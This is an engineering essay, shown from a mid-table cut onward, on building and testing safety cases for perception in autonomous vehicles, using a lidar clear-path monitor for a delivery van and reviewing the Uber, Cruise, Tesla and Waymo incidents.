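| The model (how it simplifies the system, and whether it is valid) | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users, faults and fixed tools | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The last row represents about 54 labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted.

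The true share may be somewhat higher, because some papers build their perception assumptions into the model, and the survey counted those as modelling. The survey also left out security research, where one would expect to find assumptions about deceived sensors. Still, the low figure matters to anyone who uses a published proof in a safety case. A proof about a model applies to the real van only if its assumptions hold on the street, which is hard to check when they are unstated.

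Li and colleagues give a good example of a sensing assumption. A safety proof holds only if every window of m measurements is missing at most k. The van's builder could assume that at most two of any ten lidar sweeps are missing, and the van could check this as it drives. The assumption covers only missing data, so ten sweeps that all arrive with the same false echo would satisfy it.

### The endorsement and its evidence

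The van's original rule treated 15 metres of road echoes as proof of a clear path, so it failed to rule out the half-raised tail-lift. A better version is: "The brake controller may treat the van's path as clear for 15 metres if, within the last 0.2 seconds, the lidar has received echoes from the road surface all the way from the bumper to 30 metres ahead, with no gap that could hide anything 15 centimetres wide and tall in the first 15 metres."

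The check uses distant echoes to detect the tail-lift and near echoes to detect small children. With the lidar 2.2 metres up, a beam that lands 10 metres away is still 1.1 metres above the road at 5 metres, so it passes over a 90-centimetre-tall child standing there. But the child hides the road from 5 metres to about 8.5 metres, and the missing echoes from that stretch make the check fail. A dark coat that returns no echo also leaves a gap, so the van slows down for it.

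The time limit matters because the van moves 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds. It needs about 10 metres to stop, which leaves 3.3 metres to spare.

Three kinds of evidence could support the endorsement. Because such a monitor can be very short, engineers can prove that its code performs the check as written. They can stage encounters on a test track with dummies of different sizes, standing, crouching and lying down, in clothes from matt black to reflective. They can also compare the van's recordings from its real route with those from a lidar on a roadside mast.

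Suppose that once every ten hours a pedestrian is in the van's path and only braking will save them. To stay within one collision in ten million hours, the check may wrongly pass in at most one such encounter in a million. If the team stages 10,000 independent encounters without a wrong pass, it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 3,300, which is 300 times the allowed rate. The Integration Safety Case for Perception offers a way to divide such a target among situations, but the total amount of evidence would still fall far short of what is needed.

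The builder has to make up the difference by reasoning. A road echo normally requires a clear line to the road, so a wrong pass needs a particular physical cause, and the builder has to list those causes and show that each is rare. For example, if somebody carries a wardrobe mirror upright across the street, it reflects the laser beam down onto the road in front of it, and the echo returns the same way. The timing matches a spot on the road behind the mirror, so the road seems to continue and the sensor misses the person behind the glass. The builder can estimate how often people carry mirrors across roads, but nobody can estimate how often an unlisted cause will occur, and this is the strongest defeater of the endorsement. The safety case should state the factor of 300 so that readers know how much of the claim depends on the list.

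The endorsement covers where people are now, but not where they might move before the van stops. The van takes almost 1.9 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.8 metres in that time. If the check included a strip that wide on each side of the van, pedestrians on the pavement would keep triggering stops. Even a correct world model doesn't describe what people will decide to do, so their movement should be covered in a separate branch of the argument on predicting behaviour. An assessor should confirm that this branch exists.

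### When it starts to rain

The claim about leaving the domain is harder to support in drizzle than in thick fog. Thick fog removes the road echoes, so the check fails by itself. In drizzle, the lidar may still receive its echoes, but if the wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s², the van needs 15.7 metres to stop from 30 km/h. It would run past the end of the stretch it had correctly found clear.

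SACE has a stage for operation outside the intended context, with activities on recognising the boundary, on the transitions across it and on a minimum-risk strategy beyond it. Applied in the obvious way, it would lead the builder to fit a wet-road sensor and then argue that the sensor is dependable. Alternatively, the van could always drive 3 km/h slower, which would remove this external sensor from the trusted base. At 27 km/h it can stop within 15 metres even on the wet road and with lidar data 0.2 seconds old. Ice is still a problem, so the fleet could keep its vans in the depot whenever frost is possible.

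Railways have an easier way to recover from degraded operation. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska describe a train that slows down when its position becomes too imprecise and speeds up again after passing a balise, a track beacon that provides precise location data. The balise is an external source that somebody has installed and vouches for. They also limit their design to freight trains, metros and trams, because they found no evidence that obstacle detection works reliably above 120 km/h.

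### Adding a learned component

The van's clear-path claim does not depend on a neural network. If the builder wants to rely on one in the safety case, for example to read traffic lights, the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover a learned sensor with a monitor around it. The case for the sensor draws on evidence from real and simulated trials and from how the team developed it, including its data and training.

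The monitor consists of three guards. For the traffic-light reader, the environmental guard might check that the sun is not behind the signal, the health guard that the camera and computer are working, and the behaviour guard that the van does not enter a crossing while people are near it. If any check fails, the van takes a recovery action, such as stopping at the line.

Listing three guards doesn't show that they are enough, so the templates call for a "side claim", a separate claim that justifies a step in the argument. Here, the step is from three working guards to a safe component. An assessor reviewing this claim should look for shared causes of failure. If the environmental guard estimates the sun's position from the same camera image that the traffic-light reader uses, glare could mislead both. A clock and an almanac would give the sun's position without the camera, but they couldn't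 account for a reflection from an office window.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the templates to support users' own thinking, and they ran two workshops with outside experts to look for defeaters. They acknowledge that calculating the confidence that remains after accounting for doubts is still a research topic. In many cases, people will judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. That is reasonable, but a tired team could mark every claim "adequate" without examining it, so the case should record who raised each defeater and what evidence was used to resolve it.

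In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) hold that assurance for AI-based systems still has gaps compared with the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments themselves and propose extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that these extensions, even combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps, which is probably accurate. For the van, this is a reason to make the safety argument depend as little as possible on the learned component.

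ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is the carmakers' guidance on AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cases where a learned component gives an inadequate output even though nothing is broken. It also covers the assurance argument, data sets, testing and measures during operation. It would help with the traffic-light reader but has little bearing on a geometric lidar check.

### UL 4600 and the Safety-Critical Systems Club

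Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is a publicly available, near-final draft of UL 4600, the American standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles. The draft is mostly identical to the first edition, but the second edition revised the requirements on sensors and object tracking, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The current edition is the third, from 2023.

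Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", topics the author should consider. Haxthausen and colleagues explain that section 8 follows the data from sensing through perception and planning to control. Developers have to analyse the hazards at each stage and explain how the design reduces any risk that isn't negligible.

The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) requires the safety case to cover everything that the vehicle's safety relies on, including infrastructure and support services. For external sensors, this includes the van's map supplier and the person who cleans its lidar window. Physical attacks such as sensor damage are also in scope. The standard's lists of prompts are not exhaustive, and meeting its requirements may not be sufficient for safety.

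The scope statement of UL 4600 doesn't describe external sensors as an interface to a lower-integrity real world. An author who attributes that description to the standard should cite the clause that contains it, and an assessor should check the clause. The argument for treating sensors this way is sound even without the standard's support.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design or a number of sensors, but it does require an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the development team. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, describes the assessor's job as mainly auditing whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The technical judgement comes from a self-assessment within the development team. A certificate of conformance is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the team has challenged the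 lidar assumption.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists objectives at three levels: the single computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. The architecture level is about tolerating faults, and its objective ARC1-2 comes closest to untrusted sensing: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated."

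A system that meets that objective would catch a camera frame full of glare if its network had trained only on clear images. But an input can look familiar and still be false. The lidar frame with the wardrobe mirror shows an ordinary empty street, and a satellite position on the wrong side of the road looks like any other pair of coordinates. A builder who meets ARC1-2 with a detector for unusual inputs therefore still needs cross-checks and error bounds for false inputs that look ordinary. The Club says its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and does not consider them "proven through use".

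### Faulty arguments and how to recognise them

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) describe mistakes they have seen in safety arguments, mostly for road vehicles. Many of these mistakes concern sensing, and certain phrases in a draft are often signs of them.

| Phrase in a draft | What the assessor should ask for |
|---|---|
| "All three sensors would have to fail at once" | Joint miss rates, measured separately in each condition |
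| "This radar is already in two million cars" | The version, the conditions and what the driver was doing |
| "The lidar has never caused a collision" | Every near miss, and who decided its cause |
| "That situation is unrealistic" | Data on how often it happens |
| "We have fixed every failure found in testing" | New tests since the last fix |
| "The update changes only a few lines" | An analysis of everything those lines can affect |
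| "The main computer can clear a false alarm" | Proof that it cannot clear a true one |

The assumption of independence is the easiest to spot because it usually comes with a very small number obtained by multiplication. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019) lists it alongside the habit of dismissing faults as "unrealistic". Its example of such a fault is a lightning strike on a moving vehicle, which has happened. A designer may accept such an event as rare enough, but only after a risk analysis. A real safety case would need the same analysis to support Chen and Shin's exclusion of perfectly coordinated false messages.

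The same post warns against voting between complete driving systems. Two systems may have equally good plans for avoiding an obstacle, one passing on the left and the other on the right, but following the average of the two plans would hit it.

Arguments from experience are harder to judge because the experience is often real. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) and the posts published with it describe several ways it can mislead. A radar may have a good record in driver-assistance systems, where a driver could brake when it missed something. The driver's presence may also have lowered its ASIL, so the builder of a driverless van has to redo the rating. Carmakers also tend to order customised versions, so the radar with the good record may differ slightly from the one on the van.

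Records can leave failures out as well. If a backup catches most errors, people have little reason to report them, and the sensor looks more reliable than it is. If a company measures progress by how seldom its safety mechanisms intervene, staff have a reason to count fewer interventions. And if investigators blame each incident on something other than the lidar, its record will show no failures, regardless of how many people the van hits. Under the strict definition, a sensing error counts no matter who was at fault, which makes it harder for the van's builder to leave out these failures.

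Human driving data also misses hazards that drivers avoid. A post that accompanies *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) describes this "human filter" with a hypothetical emergency braking system that works badly in tight bends. Drivers slow down for such bends, so the problem never shows up in crash statistics, but an automated car that takes them faster would expose it. Crash catalogues like the one Salay and colleagues suggest have the same gap, so an assessor who sees one in a draft should ask which ordinary scenes the team has also tested.

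Claims based on test mileage fail because the distances required are too long. In 2016, US traffic had one death per 85 million vehicle miles. To be 95 per cent sure of matching that rate, a fleet would have to drive 255 million miles without a death. The requirement rises to 403 million miles after one death and 535 million after two. Any change that affects safety, such as a retrained detector, normally restarts the count.

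Fixing each problem as it appears isn't enough, because a fix can introduce new faults and a huge number of rare problems may remain. Many vehicles can also meet the same problem at once. On Halloween, people in strange costumes walk in front of vehicles across the fleet on the same evening, so a detector that fails on costumes could cause several injuries before anyone can write a fix. A simulator can reproduce the costumes only if someone has thought to include them.

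The last phrase in the table may be the most dangerous, because it is usually added late and for good reasons. A simple monitor stops the van for steam from a drain, customers complain, and a developer lets the main software override the monitor. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019) explains that this makes the main software safety-critical, which the monitor was meant to avoid. A health signal from the main computer doesn't solve the problem, because a timer can keep sending it after most of the software has crashed, and software that is running normally can still be wrong about the steam.

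The post proposes testing any such design by supposing that the unassured part is malicious and knows every detail of the system, then asking whether it could cause harm. If it could, the builder must develop that part to high integrity as well, or produce strong evidence that such harm won't happen in practice.

As written, the van's own endorsement fails this test because the rule requires echoes along "the van's path" without specifying which component calculates that path. If the main software supplies it, a malicious version could submit an empty lane while steering towards a pedestrian, which is the same weakness *Certified Control* has. The builder can fix this by having the monitor calculate the path from the steering angle and by blocking any steering command that would take the van outside the strip the monitor has checked.

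## Testing the assumptions and watching them in service

Before the grocery van goes into service, its builder should try to make every assumption in the safety case fail. The most important assumption is that an echo from the road means nothing stood between the lidar and that spot. The builder has to test whether the clear-path check fails when something is in the way, and whether the van then slows down in time.

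### Damaging the data on purpose

Engineers can run the cheapest tests off the road. They take lidar recordings from ordinary drives, corrupt them in a controlled way and run the monitor on the result.

| Change to the recording | Real problem it imitates | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all echoes from a patch of road | A dark coat that returns no light | The check fails |
| Delay every sweep by 0.3 seconds | An overloaded computer | The check fails |
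| Repeat one sweep for two seconds, with fresh time stamps | A frozen lidar unit | The check fails |
| Tilt every beam by one degree | A bent bracket | The check fails, because the road 30 metres away seems half a metre too high or too low |
| Add false echoes close to the van | Rain or snow | The van slows smoothly |

The van as specified would fail the frozen-sweep test. Its endorsement requires data less than 0.2 seconds old, but a faulty unit could keep sending its last good sweep with a new time stamp. In two seconds at 27 km/h, the van covers all 15 metres that the old sweep showed as clear. This is easy to fix because real distance readings vary slightly from sweep to sweep, so the monitor can reject an exact repeat.

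These tests are only as realistic as the edits. Deleting echoes at random imitates fog poorly, because fog removes distant echoes first, adds false ones nearby and also blurs the camera image. Engineers should degrade all the sensors together and check the edits against some recordings made in real fog. They should also put real mud and water on the lidar window, because the unit's software processes the signal before anyone can record it, and edited recordings don't test that step.

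Ordinary recordings contain few of the situations most likely to defeat the check. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that rare failures and unsafe scenarios are under-represented in the data used for machine learning. The same is true of test data. A month of deliveries may not include anyone carrying a mirror, so the builder has to stage such encounters and keep them as a separate test set.

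The miss rate from a rare-condition set must be weighted by how often the condition occurs before it can be used to estimate misses on the street. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 2,000 involves somebody carrying a large reflective object. If the check wrongly passes in 4 of 200 staged encounters, the miss rate is 2 per cent, and the condition adds one miss per 100,000 encounters overall. If the check never wrongly passes in the 200, the builder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the condition adds less than one miss per 130,000 encounters. Without staging, it would take about 400,000 pedestrian encounters to collect 200 with the condition.

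The least reliable number in that calculation is the one in 2,000, which has to come from counting people on real streets. Once developers have adjusted the software until it passes the test set, they need new examples to find out whether they have fixed the problem in general or only in those 200 cases.

### Simulators and test tracks

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight. It is dependable for geometry, such as working out which laser beams would hit a tail-lift of a given thickness at a given height, but less so for predicting how light behaves when it hits a wet road or a scratched lidar window.

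That limits what a simulated miss rate can prove. Suppose one street encounter in 10,000 involves a surface or shape that the simulator reproduces incorrectly. The real check might miss every one of these, so even a billion simulated encounters without a miss could not show that the miss rate on the street is below one in 10,000.

Simulation is more useful for finding problems. The builder can vary the height, thickness and distance of the tail-lift, pick the combinations that come closest to defeating the check, and try those on a test track. Engineers can then rebuild the track trials in the simulator and compare the echoes. Where the echoes differ, they have to correct the simulator or stop using it for that kind of scene.

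Track tests use real lidar, real brakes and real weather, and the engineers know exactly where they put the dummy. But a team that stages an encounter every two minutes completes only 240 in an eight-hour day.

### Why it takes 300,000 encounters

Suppose the builder wants to show that the check misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. This is still ten times looser than the rate that the van's safety argument needs. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is

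(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, a van whose miss rate is one in 100,000 must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If p is one in 100,000, n is about 300,000. At 240 a day, the track team would need 1,250 working days, or about five years.

A miss doesn't have to end the test, but the test will take longer. The builder needs about 474,000 encounters in total with one miss, and about 630,000 with two. The builder must plan for this extension before starting, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will sometimes pass a bad system.

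A van that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the test. If its true miss rate is one in 300,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss. At one in a million, the chance is 74 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 5.8 million.

The most likely mistake is to count tests as independent when they are not. A lidar that sweeps ten times a second may record 40 sweeps as the van approaches one pedestrian, but these count as one test because they all come from the same encounter. At that rate, a team that counted 300,000 sweeps as 300,000 tests would have only 7,500 independent tests, enough to support a claim of one in 2,500.

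Separate encounters can also resemble one another, because a van meets the same people on the same street in the same weather. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of encounters in a group and r is the correlation between them. If a van has 100 encounters a day and r is 0.05, the divisor is about 6. The 300,000 encounters then count as roughly 50,000, and the builder needs 1.8 million. The correction is rough when misses are this rare, but ignoring it is worse.

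Fifty vans with human drivers on board would have 5,000 encounters a day and reach 1.8 million in about a year. Somebody would still have to find the misses without relying on the lidar under test. A change to the lidar software during that year could invalidate the count so far. Few builders will complete such a programme before release, so part of the evidence has to come from service.

### Watching a claim in service

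A safety performance indicator ties a rate measured in service to a named claim in the safety case. If the rate crosses a set threshold, the claim is in doubt. "Collisions per million kilometres" is a useful statistic, but it doesn't help much in finding which part of the argument has failed.

For the van, the claim could be that no pedestrian is in the next 15 metres when the lidar check passes. The indicator is the number of wrong passes per 100,000 encounters. Each van saves its recordings whenever it brakes hard or touches something, or when its cameras detect a person in a stretch that the lidar check has passed. A reviewer works out whether the person was already there when the check passed. The builder also needs regular samples from a lidar on a roadside mast, to find people whom both the lidar check and the cameras missed.

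The fleet of fifty vans reaches 100,000 encounters in 20 working days. If the true rate is exactly at the limit of one in 100,000, the builder should expect one wrong pass in that period. A reasonable rule is to investigate every wrong pass and to cut the whole fleet's top speed to 13 km/h if three occur within 20 working days. At the limit, chance alone would trigger that cut in about 8 per cent of these periods. If the rate rose to ten times the limit, the cut would be triggered in more than 99 per cent of them. The builder should stop the fleet immediately after any wrong pass that injures somebody.

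The builder should write this action down before the first delivery, because if the third wrong pass comes a week before Christmas, people will be under pressure to change the threshold.

A fleet indicator works over weeks, but a van in fog has to respond within a fraction of a second. Its top speed can depend on how much road the check can confirm as clear at that moment. If the van brakes at only 3 m/s², takes half a second to react and uses data 0.2 seconds old, the limits are:

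| Road confirmed as clear | Top speed |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 27 km/h |
| 10 m | 21 km/h |
| 5 m | 13 km/h |
| Less than 5 m | The van stops |

The time the vans spend in the lower rows is also a useful indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anybody gets hurt. If one van keeps slowing to 21 km/h on clear, dry mornings, its lidar window is probably dirty.

Stopping has its own risks. A van that stops in a traffic lane in fog may be hit from behind, so designers often prefer to have it pull over. But to pull over, the van must move using sensors that its software has just flagged as unreliable.

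### Tempe: an object without a history

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. US accident investigators at the NTSB found that the system had reported no sensor failures on the trip. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. Their report sets out what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
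|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle's software never labelled her a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and went back to predicting that she was standing still.

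The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the collision, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make the impact less severe. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was the remaining safeguard, had been streaming a television show and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash.

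The software did not compare the object's successive positions regardless of its label. Uber later changed it to keep that history. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging, but it comes from replaying a crash whose cause the developers already knew.

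The old software made some allowance for unreliable sensors. It ignored objects it couldn't identify unless they were directly in the car's path, and it waited before acting on an alarm. Both choices kept the car driving when the sensor data was uncertain. The van's clear-path rule has the opposite effect, because any object that blocks the road echoes makes the van slow down, even if the object hasn't been identified.

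### San Francisco: the manoeuvre after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her as well. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact.

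The software's worst errors came after the collision, which it classified as a side impact. The response to a side impact was to pull over rather than stay put. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. As a result, the car drove on for about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, with the woman underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She survived with injuries. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her.

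The car lacked two checks. Its software had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it and had observed nothing to show that she had left, so it should have treated her disappearance from the world model as a reason to stay still. It should also have required positive evidence that the space around and beneath the car was clear before moving again. The pull-over manoeuvre was meant as a safe response, but it relied on a collision type and a position that nobody had endorsed for that purpose. For the van, a simple rule would be to stay put after any contact until a person has looked underneath.

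Cruise lost its Californian driverless permits on 24 October. One reason the state's motor vehicle department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Even a well-chosen performance indicator doesn't help if the people who hold the recordings leave out the important part.

### Tesla: counting what the cameras cannot see

In the Tesla crashes, glare, fog or dust degraded the camera images, and FSD either kept operating as if the images were clear or warned the driver too late. NHTSA says that in each additional crash it found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD lacked a reliable measure of how far the cameras could see, available early enough for the driver to take over.

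The investigation is now an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's July letter were due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

Much of what NHTSA requested in that letter could serve as performance indicators for a safety case. The agency asked for the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert. Other requests covered how often the degradation detector is right, the number of missed and false detections, and monthly mileage in each driving mode.

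Some of NHTSA's questions concern false alarms. The agency asks which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that, on the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in those vehicles, citing the low hazard demonstrated. A manufacturer under pressure over both false alarms and missed detections needs figures for each.

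Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. An indicator based on crash reports can't protect anyone during a seven-month delay like this one.

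### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has issued a series of recalls over how its cars respond to their surroundings.

| Recall | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off before a school bus had finished signalling | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | Limits on where and in what weather they drive, until a final fix |
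| July 2026 | Entered motorway construction zones | Software update, including lower speed when the car may be in one |
| November 2026 | Entered closed motorway lanes | No motorway driving, until a final fix |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Fixed in software before the recall |

Waymo's report on the flood case, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on 20 April and drove into the flooded section at reduced speed. Perception had worked, but the car had no rule requiring it to stop at that level of doubt. Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected systems the same day, using weather controls and map changes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem with cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then set off too early.

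Misreading the surroundings played a larger part in the construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 systems. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. That seven cars made the same mistake in one day also illustrates why encounters are not independent.

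Waymo stopped some motorway driving, updated the software and began returning to motorways on 25 June, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then withdrew from motorways nationwide. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the two recalls followed within days. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

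The July remedy slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it depended on the kind of recognition that had failed. Keeping the cars off motorways is a blunt remedy, like leaving the grocery vans in the depot when frost is possible, but it is much easier to defend in a safety case because it doesn't depend on that recognition.

### Crashes without a comparison group

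These incidents are good evidence against claims that something cannot happen. The Tempe and San Francisco incidents show that a vehicle can be unsafe even when its sensors are working. The November recall shows that the July update had not solved the closed-lane problem.

These crash cases are much weaker evidence that treating sensors as low-integrity inputs makes vehicles safer. Regulators and journalists selected them because something went wrong, and with hindsight it is easy to name a missing check for almost any crash. Finding that nine out of ten crashed vehicles lacked a certain cross-check would not show that the check prevents crashes if nine out of ten vehicles on the road lacked it too. Crash reports also leave out the drives on which the same check would have stopped a vehicle unnecessarily.

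Several of the failures had causes other than trust in raw sensor data. Uber's software had the detections but discarded their history, and Waymo's car detected the flood. A builder could label every sensor "low", endorse each reading carefully and still make both mistakes. In other cases, the facts are not yet known. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's opening summary doesn't establish when the sensors could first have detected the child, or whether the car should have been driving more slowly past the parked vehicles.

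Rivers mentions Waymo's statement that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If true, that is a strong point in favour of the cars, but it doesn't show how much any one check on their sensors contributes. The mileage that NHTSA has requested from Tesla would make it possible to calculate crash rates, but these could make FSD look safer than it is, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may avoid using it in the conditions where it does worst.

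The van's builder could run a fairer comparison before release. While a human drives each van, the lidar monitor could record every moment it would have braked, without actually braking. Reviewers could then check those moments against a record of the road that doesn't depend on the van's own sensors. The same drives would show both how many dangerous errors the monitor would have caught and how often it would have stopped the van unnecessarily.
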